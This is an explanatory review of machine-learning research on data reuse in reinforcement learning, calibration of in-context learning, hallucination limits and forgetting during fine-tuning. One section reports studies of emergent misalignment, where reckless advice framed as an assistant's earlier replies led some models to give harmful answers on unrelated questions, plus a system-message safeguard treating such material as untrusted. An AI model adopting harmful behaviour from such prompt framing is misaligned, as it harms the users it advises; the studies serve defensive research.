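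To fix this, they normalised the critic's features, the numbers it passes to its final layer. Normalisation treats the features as a vector and divides it by its length, so both (3, 4) and (300, 400) become (0.6, 0.8). The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Because the feature vector always has length 1, the earlier layers can't push the value estimate above the length of the final layer's weight vector. With normalisation, the agent started learning immediately even after 100,000 updates on its first 1,000 interactions.

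Hussing and colleagues then compared normalisation with resets on 15 simulated tasks. Normalisation clearly improved on the plain agent at both 8 and 32 updates per interaction. With 8 updates, it performed about as well on average as resets did with 32. So preventing divergence can provide much of the benefit of resets with a quarter of the updates.

The agents had other problems besides divergence. Normalised agents did slightly worse with 32 updates than with 8, and resetting the actor recovered a meaningful part of the loss. Combining normalisation with resets of both networks gave the highest average performance. In a hopping-robot task, resets worked better than normalisation until the researchers removed the second value network, which suggests that overly pessimistic value estimates were holding the agent back. Removing that network made learning unstable in some other tasks.

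Other results suggest that early experience and heavy reuse are not the whole explanation. When agents learned to make a humanoid robot run with 32 updates per interaction, their value estimates diverged at various points in training, not just near the start. In tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random, while normalised agents learned well with only one update per interaction. Divergence can therefore prevent learning even with little reuse. Hussing and colleagues add that resets help only if the agent has already collected some useful experience.

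The two explanations overlap, since the primacy bias as first defined covers any damage from learning badly from early data, which could include divergence. The later experiments make it less likely that memorising early records is the main cause, and more likely that errors in the value estimates are.

### Adjusting the other settings

A higher update-to-data ratio may also need a different learning rate and batch size. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) studied this on 12 simulated tasks from three collections. It measured overfitting by comparing the critic's errors on its newest records with its errors on records drawn from the whole buffer. Overfitting increased with the update-to-data ratio, and smaller batches reduced it because the agent then trained on each record fewer times.

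The best learning rate also fell as the ratio rose. In the delta rule, a lower rate reduces the noise in the final estimate. Rybkin and colleagues suggest that a lower rate also helps here because large steps towards the current targets can make it harder for the network to fit later ones.

They fitted formulas to the results. In the DeepMind Control tasks, for example, the best learning rate was proportional to ratio^(−0.26) and the best batch size to ratio^(−0.47). The number of interactions needed to reach a given score was

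interactions needed = minimum × (1 + (ratio ÷ 0.45)^(−0.74))

The table shows what the fitted formulas predict when the ratio goes from 1 to 8 and the other settings are adjusted to match.

| Value at a ratio of 8, compared with a ratio of 1 | DeepMind Control | OpenAI Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate | 58% | 54% |
| Best batch size | 38% | 50% |
| Interactions needed | 72% | 45% |
| Total computation | 217% | 181% |

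With these adjustments, agents need 28% fewer interactions in the first collection and 55% fewer in the second, but use about twice the computation. If the formulas hold at higher ratios, no amount of reuse could reduce the number of interactions below 64% of the original requirement in the first collection or 28% in the second.

Rybkin and colleagues also compared their adjusted settings with the usual practice of tuning the learning rate and batch size at one ratio and keeping the same values at others. The adjusted settings needed less data at the other ratios, and the advantage grew as the ratio increased. Someone who raises the ratio without adjusting these settings may therefore blame reuse for errors that the old settings caused.

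*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) varied the network size, the batch size and the ratio together. In a task where a humanoid robot learns to crawl, larger batches reduced a small critic's errors on its training records but could increase its errors on records it hadn't trained on. For large critics, larger batches usually reduced both kinds of error, unless the batches were extremely large.

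To find the cause, the researchers trained a second critic to match the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was small, the second critic had larger errors on new records, whatever its size. When the main critic was large, even a smaller second critic could match its targets well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the size of the network learning from them. This is further evidence that bootstrapping, rather than ordinary memorisation, causes much of the problem.

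At any network size, the best batch size still fell as the ratio rose. So Fu and colleagues show directly that larger networks tolerate larger batches, but their evidence that larger networks tolerate more reuse is indirect. For the same computation, increasing only the ratio required 26% more data on average than increasing both the ratio and the network size in the recommended proportions. The learning rate mattered less than in the earlier study. Using a standard rate instead of the best one changed the amount of data needed by at most about 5%.

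Most of the harm in these studies comes from reusing experience without suitable safeguards or settings. At 32 updates per interaction, the score was 301 without resets and 651 with them after the same number of interactions. But reuse makes existing weaknesses more dangerous, because errors in the targets have more chances to build up before new experience can correct them. A setup that works well at one update per interaction may therefore fail at 32.

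The evidence for this conclusion comes from simulated robots and games, and it is stronger for sample efficiency than for lasting error. Both scaling studies measure how much data an agent needs to first reach a target score, so an agent that reaches the target and then gets worse counts the same as one that stays there.

### Rewarding imperfect attempts

An agent can also learn more from its early attempts if they earn rewards more easily. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses this with a simple mathematical model. A small network makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and its only feedback is whether the whole series met the criterion for a reward. After a rewarded series, the network adjusts its weights to make every choice in that series more likely. Each series is used for one update, so the errors in this model don't come from replay.

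In the model, a laxer criterion speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy. Patel and colleagues also found this kind of trade-off between speed and accuracy in experiments with variants of two video games, Bossfight and Pong.

For example, suppose each series has 12 choices and a beginner guesses at random. The beginner gets all 12 right only once in 4,096 attempts, but gets at least nine right about once in 14. Accepting nine makes rewards about 300 times as common, so the beginner has something to learn from much sooner. But on average, 22% of the choices in rewarded attempts are wrong, and the update reinforces them along with the right ones.

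The laxer criterion becomes less useful later in training. A learner that gets 95% of its choices right would earn a reward on 99.8% of attempts, so the rewards would give it almost no information about its remaining mistakes. If all 12 choices had to be right, it would earn a reward on only 54% of attempts, and none of the choices it reinforced would be wrong. A designer could therefore start with a lax criterion and tighten it as the agent improves. Patel and colleagues derive a related schedule that makes the task harder during training by lengthening the series of choices.

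## Adapting to a few examples in the prompt

The agents in the replay experiments needed thousands of interactions, and often more weight updates than that, to learn a task. A language model can adapt to a new task within a single request. Suppose a shop wants to sort customer messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other". It puts a few labelled messages at the top of the prompt and a new message at the bottom, and the model continues the pattern by supplying a label. This is called in-context learning, because the model adapts to the examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

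Language models have no faster way to adapt than in-context learning, which takes a handful of examples, needs no training run, and affects the next answer. The speed comes from a strong prior. The model has already learned many tasks in training, so the examples often only need to show which one the user wants.

Adding examples can change how many answers are wrong, and it can separately change how confident the model is in the wrong ones.

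### The first few examples

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy and calibration error rise together on OpenBook QA, a pattern typical of LLaMA-30B. The first example raised accuracy on all eight tasks and calibration error on six. The table shows results for three of those six as the researchers added more examples.

| Examples in prompt | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: calibration error | OpenBook QA: accuracy | OpenBook QA: calibration error | Commonsense QA: accuracy | Commonsense QA: calibration error |
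|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.083 | 39% | 0.036 | 36% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.163 | 56% | 0.231 | 59% | 0.232 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.139 | 60% | 0.255 | 61% | 0.290 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.112 | 65% | 0.206 | 64% | 0.283 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.080 | 66% | 0.191 | 65% | 0.289 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration first gets worse and then better as examples are added. This fits SST-2, the film review task, where eight examples brought the calibration error back to its starting level, but not Commonsense QA, where the error was still six times as high as with no examples. Four of the seven tasks with results for eight examples still had a higher calibration error than at the start.

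In the two question-answering tasks, each example also included an explanation before the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that calibration got much worse when the model wrote explanations, so the explanations may account for part of the rise.

In such tasks, the share of wrong answers that were confident also grew with the number of examples. But the total number of confident errors didn't necessarily rise. On OpenBook QA, eight examples cut wrong answers from 61 to 34 per 100, so confident errors became more common only if their share of the wrong answers grew by more than about 80%.

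Extra examples help more when they differ from one another. On SST-2, the smaller LLaMA-7B had 74% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.098 with one example, and 95% and 0.064 with eight different examples. Zhang and colleagues also filled the prompt by repeating a single example in two ways. One gave 82% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.111, and the other gave 61% and 0.219. The second kind of repetition therefore led to more errors and less reliable confidence than using the example once.

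### Prompt examples or fine-tuning

A user with little labelled data can also fine-tune the model on it, which changes the model's weights. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt on seven classification tasks with small training sets, using Flan-T5-large, an older model trained to follow instructions.

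Their calibration figures for SST-2 and RTE, both two-label tasks, can't be right. On SST-2, they report a calibration error of about 0.91 alongside an accuracy of 95%. If the two labels' probabilities add up to 1, the chosen label always has at least 50%, and the calibration error can't exceed about 0.53 at that accuracy. The RTE figures have the same problem, which casts some doubt on their other figures.

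In the other five tasks, calibration improved where prompt examples improved the answers, and got worse where they clearly made the answers worse. On a task that involves working out what a user wants, examples raised the score from 29 to 40 and lowered the calibration error from 0.23 to 0.13. On passages from party manifestos, the score fell from 14.5 to 13.0 and the calibration error rose from 0.43 to 0.48.

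Fine-tuning did much better on both tasks, scoring 80 and 36, with calibration errors of 0.01 and 0.20. But on SST-5, which sorts reviews into five grades, fine-tuning raised the score from 42 to 46 and the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.40. Li and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for tasks the model wasn't trained on. For familiar tasks, they suggest combining prompt examples with a correction to the model's confidence.

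### Whether newer models show the same pattern

*Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five classification tasks. It measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Giving the models ten examples instead of none raised every model's average F1 and also its calibration error, though often only slightly. For Llama 3 70B, F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.80 and calibration error from 0.17 to 0.19. For the much weaker Llama 2 7B, F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.46 and calibration error from 0.35 to 0.46.

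Cheng and colleagues also found that the models assigned about the same confidence to right and wrong answers, a fault that calibration error can miss. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 answers right. The first assigns 80% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 60% confidence to 50 answers, of which 25 are right, and 100% confidence to the other 50, of which 45 are right. Both have a calibration error of 0.10. Someone with time to check 50 answers would catch 25 of the second model's 30 errors by starting with the least confident answers, but only about 15 of the first model's 30, because its answers all have the same confidence.

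The most recent evidence comes from *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026). They tested three small open models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, on eight tasks, including answering medical questions, detecting toxic comments and deciding when to use a software tool. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, on four of these tasks.

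More examples usually raised accuracy but improved calibration only a little. Across the three open models, the average calibration error was 0.190 for prompts with 3 to 10 examples and 0.181 for prompts with 5 to 15. In one of the tool-use tasks, calibration got worse as Dhar and colleagues added examples, even though accuracy stayed about the same.

The old pattern therefore only partly holds. Accuracy still improves more than calibration does, but average calibration error now falls slightly beyond the first few examples. These averages start at three examples, so they can't show whether the first example still causes a sharp rise in calibration error. The study included only one commercial model, so it is also unclear how far the results apply to the strongest current systems.

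The choice of examples in the prompt can matter more than their number. When Dhar and colleagues chose examples similar to the new case instead of picking them at random, Phi-4-mini's average accuracy rose from 59% to 70% and its average calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.183, though similar examples didn't help on every task.

### Correcting the model's confidence

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, did little for LLaMA-2-7B. The best of three ways of fitting its one parameter lowered average calibration error from 0.099 to 0.077 on SST-2 and from 0.203 to 0.190 on CB, a task about whether one statement follows from another.

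Zhang and colleagues had more success with scaling-binning, which rescales the confidences, sorts them into ten equal groups and replaces each confidence with its group's average. It lowered the average calibration error to 0.010 on SST-2 and 0.094 on CB, but it needs extra labelled data to set up. A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee useful confidences. If a method gave every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, its calibration error would be almost zero, but the confidences couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

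Another approach is to ask the same question several times in different ways. Li and colleagues varied the examples and the wording of the prompt, took the highest probability each label received in any run, and rescaled these to add up to 1. This cut the calibration error by 43% on average, though that figure may include the two doubtful tasks. Cheng and colleagues showed the model each new case together with two unlabelled ones and asked it to label all three. They kept only the label for the new case and averaged its probabilities over runs with different companion cases. This takes ten runs per answer, but for Llama 3 70B it lowered the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.09 and raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.77 without any labelled examples.

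Dhar and colleagues instead use the labelled examples already in the prompt to test the model. Their program, CalibFormer, works in three steps:

1. The language model goes through the examples in order and predicts each label from the examples before it.
2. The program records how confident the model was each time and whether it was right.
3. A small network with about 610,000 weights uses this record, together with the model's confidence in its new answer, to estimate the probability that the new answer is right.

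The researchers trained this network once, on three other language models and ten other tasks. The table shows average calibration errors for prompts with randomly chosen examples. The temperature scaling here also uses the model's predictions on the prompt's own examples.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
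| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

CalibFormer cut the calibration error by more than half for every model, but temperature scaling alone achieved much of that reduction. Temperature scaling had failed with LLaMA-2-7B, and it may have worked here because of the models used. Dhar and colleagues describe modern language models as generally overconfident, and a single number can correct a model that is too confident nearly everywhere.

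None of this changes the model's answers. With random examples on a task with 15 labels for harmful and harmless prompts, CalibFormer reduced Phi-4-mini's calibration error from 0.465 to 0.093, but the model still got only 26% of the answers right. Where calibration is already good, the correction can make it slightly worse. On one task it raised Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error from 0.043 to 0.063. CalibFormer works only for classification, and it needs the probabilities of the possible labels, which commercial providers release only in part.

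### Learning too much from the examples

With only a few examples, the model must also infer how widely their pattern applies. Emergent misalignment is an extreme form of overgeneralisation, in which harmful examples on one narrow subject lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated ones. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning, but in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can cause it too. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that the misalignment grew stronger when instructions prioritised the context.

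In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what about the examples causes this. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports, and presented each set in two ways. In one, the answers appeared as an assistant's earlier replies, with the next reply left for the model to write. In the other, the same answers appeared as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 other questions, and a second AI model judged its answers.

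When the harmful advice appeared as earlier replies, the share of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher for money and 32 points higher for sports than when it appeared as documents. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. To check whether the effect spread to other subjects, Liu and colleagues also analysed 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. On these, the money examples led to 29% misaligned answers as earlier replies and 1% as documents. Human reviewers who didn't know how the model had received the examples confirmed the difference. The effect was 16 points for examples that stated false beliefs instead of giving harmful advice.

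A further experiment used only documents and separately varied whether their content was harmful and whether the prompt included an instruction to continue the pattern in them.

| Content of the documents | Misaligned answers without the request | Misaligned answers with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice about money | 0% | 54% |
| Harmful advice about sports | 1% | 54% |
| Safe advice on either subject | 0% | 0% |

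The effect therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue the behaviour it showed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same result, since a model that obeys a request to imitate harmful advice will give harmful advice. That explanation fits the first experiment less well, because its prompts did not explicitly ask the model to continue and the effect still appeared on unrelated questions.

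With the money examples, the effect on Gemini was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, where the model refused more often. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak one only with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, and a group of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

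A safeguard in the prompt also worked well. Liu and colleagues added a system message (a standing instruction with higher priority than the user's text) that labeled the harmful material as untrusted evidence. In four tests, this reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero. They didn't test attacks designed to get around the safeguard.

### Flexibility and retention

Fast learning from context can also cause errors later, because the model retains less of what it learns. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) studied this in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, using small neural networks that could learn both from context and by changing their weights (in-weight learning).

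One of their tasks came from an experiment with people. Coloured animals had hidden positions on a five-by-five grid, with the colour setting one coordinate and the animal the other. The learner saw nine of the 25 combinations and had to work out where the others belonged. A network that could learn only by changing its weights memorised the nine but did poorly on new combinations. According to Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning*, the network could place new combinations after practising on 12,000 similar tasks. Learning slowly across many tasks had enabled it to learn the next one quickly.

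A network's earlier training also determined what it could learn quickly. In another experiment, Russin and colleagues trained a network on categories that depended on a single feature. It could then learn new single-feature categories from examples in context, but it struggled with categories that depended on two features at once and had to learn those mainly by changing its weights.

The two kinds of learning compete because errors drive weight changes. When a network can get the answer from context, it makes few errors, so its weights change little and it retains less. The delta rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a correct response has a strength of 1 and the network's response is the sum of what the context supplies and what the weights store. The weights start at zero, and each trial adds a tenth of the remaining error to them.

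| Strength of the response | No help from context | Context supplies 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0.9 |
| After ten trials | 0.65 | 0.965 |
| After the context is removed | 0.65 | 0.065 |

The learner with help from context makes much smaller errors during practice than the learner without it, but much larger errors afterwards. A test during practice would therefore make the learner that retains less look better.

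Russin and colleagues connect this with earlier findings in people. When people can hold new information in working memory, their brains show weaker signals of prediction error, and they remember the information less well later. The order of examples also affects people differently from networks that learn only through their weights. In the original grid experiment, 47 of 58 people could place new combinations when the examples were grouped by colour or animal, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was random. The weight-only network did better with a random order, because learning one group overwrote what it had learned from the previous one. After practice on suitable tasks, networks learning from context did better with grouped examples, as people do. The researchers' model can reproduce these patterns, but the brain may produce them differently.

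A language model in ordinary use retains nothing from the examples once they leave the prompt, because its weights don't change while it answers. The user must supply the examples again each time or fine-tune the model.

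## Changing a model's weights with a small amount of new data

A shop that doesn't want to list its new products in every prompt can fine-tune its model on questions and answers about them. But the weights that store the new facts also store what the model already knew, so fine-tuning can make the model wrong about old facts. The new facts can also turn up in answers where they don't belong.

Some errors would remain even if training did no damage, because training data leave out many of the facts that people ask about.

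### Facts that appear only once

Many facts follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's, so a learner has either seen the date or must guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved a lower limit on the error rate for such facts. (A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model.) The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once in the data with a real answer.

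The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be something not yet seen. Suppose a training set contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whom no other statement mentions. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being about someone the remaining statements don't mention. A new question from the same source is in almost the same position, so it has about a 20% chance of being about someone missing from the training set.

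A model that must give a birthday for someone missing from its training data is right once in 365 times. If 20% of new questions are about such people, the model gets about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of new questions wrong, even if it correctly reproduces every birthday in the data.

The theorem makes this precise under four assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independent of the answers to other questions.
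- The training data contain no errors. Each example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know".
- Later questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method then satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, w is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. For birthdays w is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. The third term matters more. With 20% singletons and δ = 0, the limit works out as follows.

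| Training examples | Error rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate with 100 million examples would be at most 20.1%, so the limit is close to what a calibrated learner can achieve. The theorem guarantees nothing in this case with fewer than about 330,000 examples, and most small fine-tuning datasets are below that size. Turing's estimate is still a reasonable guide for those datasets.

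The limit holds for every learning method, so slower training can't remove these errors. Greater sample efficiency actually reduces errors, up to a point. A learner that needs one exposure to remember a birthday will be wrong only about people it has never seen, while one that needs five will also be wrong about many people it has seen fewer than five times.

A model can avoid the remaining errors by answering "I don't know". The theorem allows for this through δ, which measures miscalibration, though not in the usual sense of a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. δ is the gap between how often the model and the training distribution produce responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/w. For example, if the training data always name a date, while the model names the dates it remembers and answers "I don't know" to the other 20% of questions, the model makes no errors, δ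 is 0.2, and the lower limit on its error rate falls to zero.

Initial training on large amounts of text tends to keep δ small, because it rewards the model for matching the frequencies in the text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect such errors in a model that has had only this training, but they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in a finished system. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

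One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one. Answering with exactly 90% confidence earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average, the same as abstaining.

### Damage to old knowledge

Fine-tuning can also cause errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured this with simple questions about facts such as a country's capital or the language of a work. They asked Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, each question in 20 runs with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model consistently got it right, and as unknown if the model never got it right.

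They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts held out of training. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format of the task, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them.

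When the researchers trained the model only on known facts, its accuracy on held-out facts stayed high. So the damage came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. The table shows final accuracy under four kinds of training.

| Training | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | not included | 96% |
| Known and new facts, standard | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, updating only attention layers | 1% | 93% |
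| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | 93% | 91% |

Attention layers pass information between the words of a text. Updating only these layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts. This is useful for changing how a model answers without adding to its knowledge. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, updating all the attention layers still did too much damage, so the researchers had to train only a smaller part of them.

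After standard training, those larger models also scored 11 to 12 points lower on held-out facts than after training on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. In the small model, accuracy on facts it had answered correctly under only some prompts fell from about 64% to 43%.

The one exception was facts so weakly stored that the model never gave them as its most likely answer in the initial test. Accuracy on these facts fell from around 16% to 5% after training on known facts alone, but only to about 14% after training that included new facts. Removing new facts from the training data therefore doesn't protect everything the model knows.

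### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while keeping its predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues applied it in three steps:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy.
3. Train on known and new facts together, adding a penalty whenever the model's predicted probabilities differ from those of the frozen copy on the same text.

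The training loss becomes

loss = loss on the correct answers + λ × difference from the frozen copy's probabilities

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under standard training. The model learned the new facts at nearly the same pace, and its final accuracy on them was only about 1 point lower. A stronger penalty protected old facts better but made learning slower, so some trade-off between speed and damage remains.

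The penalty works by preserving the probabilities the model assigns to plausible answers. In a related test, it was just as effective when applied only to the 76 most likely words or word fragments at each position, but no better than standard training when applied to 76 random ones.

Limiting how much the weights themselves changed helped much less. Weight decay, which had let Kim and colleagues train longer on repeated text, left accuracy on held-out facts at 80% even at its best setting. Penalising distance from the earlier weights gave 81%. LoRA, which restricts the changes to a small number of adjustable directions, gave 83%.

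The damage was smaller on more realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 general instructions and responses, in which facts appeared only incidentally. Under standard training, accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82% to 87% after three passes, then fell to 80% after five. The net loss was about six of the 229 test questions. Self-distillation ended at 85% and produced responses of about the same quality as standard training did. Someone testing the model after each pass of standard training could also have stopped after the third, before accuracy fell.

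### Similar names do the damage

These results leave open why new facts make a model forget old ones. The model might be running out of room, or learning to answer questions whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

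After the model learned a million invented facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, compared with no more than 4 points after a million facts about random identifiers. It learned every invented fact in both cases. If the model had run out of space to store facts, or had learned to answer regardless of what it knew, both kinds of name should have caused similar drops.

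The researchers also created intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of a random identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representations of each kind of name matched its representations of real cities. The table shows the damage after fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
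|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple account of memory explains the pattern. The model represents each place as a list of numbers and gives every country a score for that place. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score for Greece, and it does so for other places too, to the extent that their representations overlap with Bergadena's:

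change in Milan's score for Greece = overlap × change in Bergadena's score for Greece

Suppose Milan's score for Italy is 3 higher than its score for Greece, and training raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 5. With an overlap of 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 3.5, so the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it rises by only 0.5, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

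In this account, the damage depends on how much the model learns about Bergadena and how similarly it treats the two names, not on how fast it learns. Five training steps that each raise Bergadena's score by 1 do the same damage as fifty that each raise it by 0.1. The experiments also suggest this: random identifiers did little harm with the same training settings, and self-distillation prevented most of the harm while delaying learning only slightly.

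Kaplan and colleagues do include the learning rate in their formula for many facts. The chance of forgetting an old fact rises with

learning rate × √(accumulated overlap ÷ dimensions) ÷ margin

The accumulated overlap is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The dimensions are the length of each representation, and the margin is how far the right answer leads before training. The derivation gives each new fact a single training step, so a lower learning rate also means learning less about each fact. The formula therefore can't show whether slower learning helps when the model ends up learning the same amount.

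The researchers use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and if the similarities in the table stand for overlap, those predictions are only partly right. A million random identifiers would have an accumulated overlap of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, while 10,000 realistic names would have at most 10,000. The formula would then predict more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a fall of no more than 4 points, compared with 10 for the realistic names. Either the relevant overlap for random identifiers is much smaller than calculated here, or the formula leaves something out.

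### Testing the learning rate directly

Kaplan and colleagues chose one learning rate as a compromise between fast learning and few hallucinations, so their results don't show what a different rate would have done. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of changing the learning rate in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, starting from a limit on how much a model can forget in one training step.

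They define forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on old tasks. The argument has three parts:

1. One step changes the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss.
2. If the network is smooth enough, the step can change the log probability of any old answer by at most a constant times its length, plus a smaller term.
3. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the loss on the current batch.

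Together these give

forgetting per step ≤ C₁ × rate × √loss + C₂ × rate² × loss

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. For small rates the first term dominates. A batch with a loss of 4 then allows twice as much forgetting as a batch with a loss of 1 at the same learning rate.

To keep the limit constant, the researchers' schedule, FINCH, divides the learning rate by the square root of the loss. A loss of 4 halves the rate used at a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of recent losses and caps the rate. It therefore usually raises the rate as training goes on, the opposite of common practice when training a network from scratch. A pretrained network can lose old skills while its loss on the new data is still high.

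The limit is an upper bound, and Prashant and colleagues don't show that actual forgetting comes close to it. It adds up over steps, so a long run can still cause a lot of forgetting. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the change to each weight. With AdamW, a steeper loss doesn't produce a proportionally longer step. The limit also doesn't depend on similarity, so it is the same for Bergadena as for a random identifier with the same loss.

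The main support for the schedule therefore comes from experiments. In one, the researchers trained two models on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They tested the new knowledge with multiple-choice questions and old skills with four benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge and instruction following.

| Model and training | Accuracy on new task | Average change on old tasks |
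|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 53.5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 52.8% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B, small learning rate | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

Lowering the learning rate throughout training reduced forgetting, but the models also learned much less new knowledge. The second result is more informative, because forgetting in those rows is low partly by selection. Prashant and colleagues chose the largest rate that kept average losses on old tasks below 2 points. Training ended after at most five passes through the data. With more passes, the slow models might have learned as much as the others, but they might also have forgotten more.

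FINCH, which slows learning only on high-loss batches, avoided most of this trade-off. Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points on the general-knowledge benchmark under standard training and 0.8 with FINCH. Llama-3-8B lost 21.7 points on instruction-following under standard training. With FINCH it lost none, but it still lost 4.2 points on one of the common-sense tests. The researchers repeated the comparison with chemistry questions and with instructions in Galician, a language the models had seen little of. Across all six combinations of model and task, the average changes on old tasks added up to −61.9 points under standard training and −3.9 with FINCH.

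Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit, worked less well. With a strict limit, Qwen3-4B still lost an average of 7.1 points on old tasks, and its accuracy on the new task fell to 71.8%.

These results complicate the simple account of memory, in which a given amount of learning does the same damage at any speed. Standard training and FINCH reached almost the same accuracy on the new task but did very different amounts of damage. One possible reason is that the simple account treats the model's representations as fixed, but in a real network they shift during training. Large early steps could change how the network represents old facts as well as new ones. A high learning rate seems to do much less harm late in training than at the start. The researchers didn't test models with more than 8 billion weights, which may behave differently.

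### Confidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less reliable. Prashant and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They scored its confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

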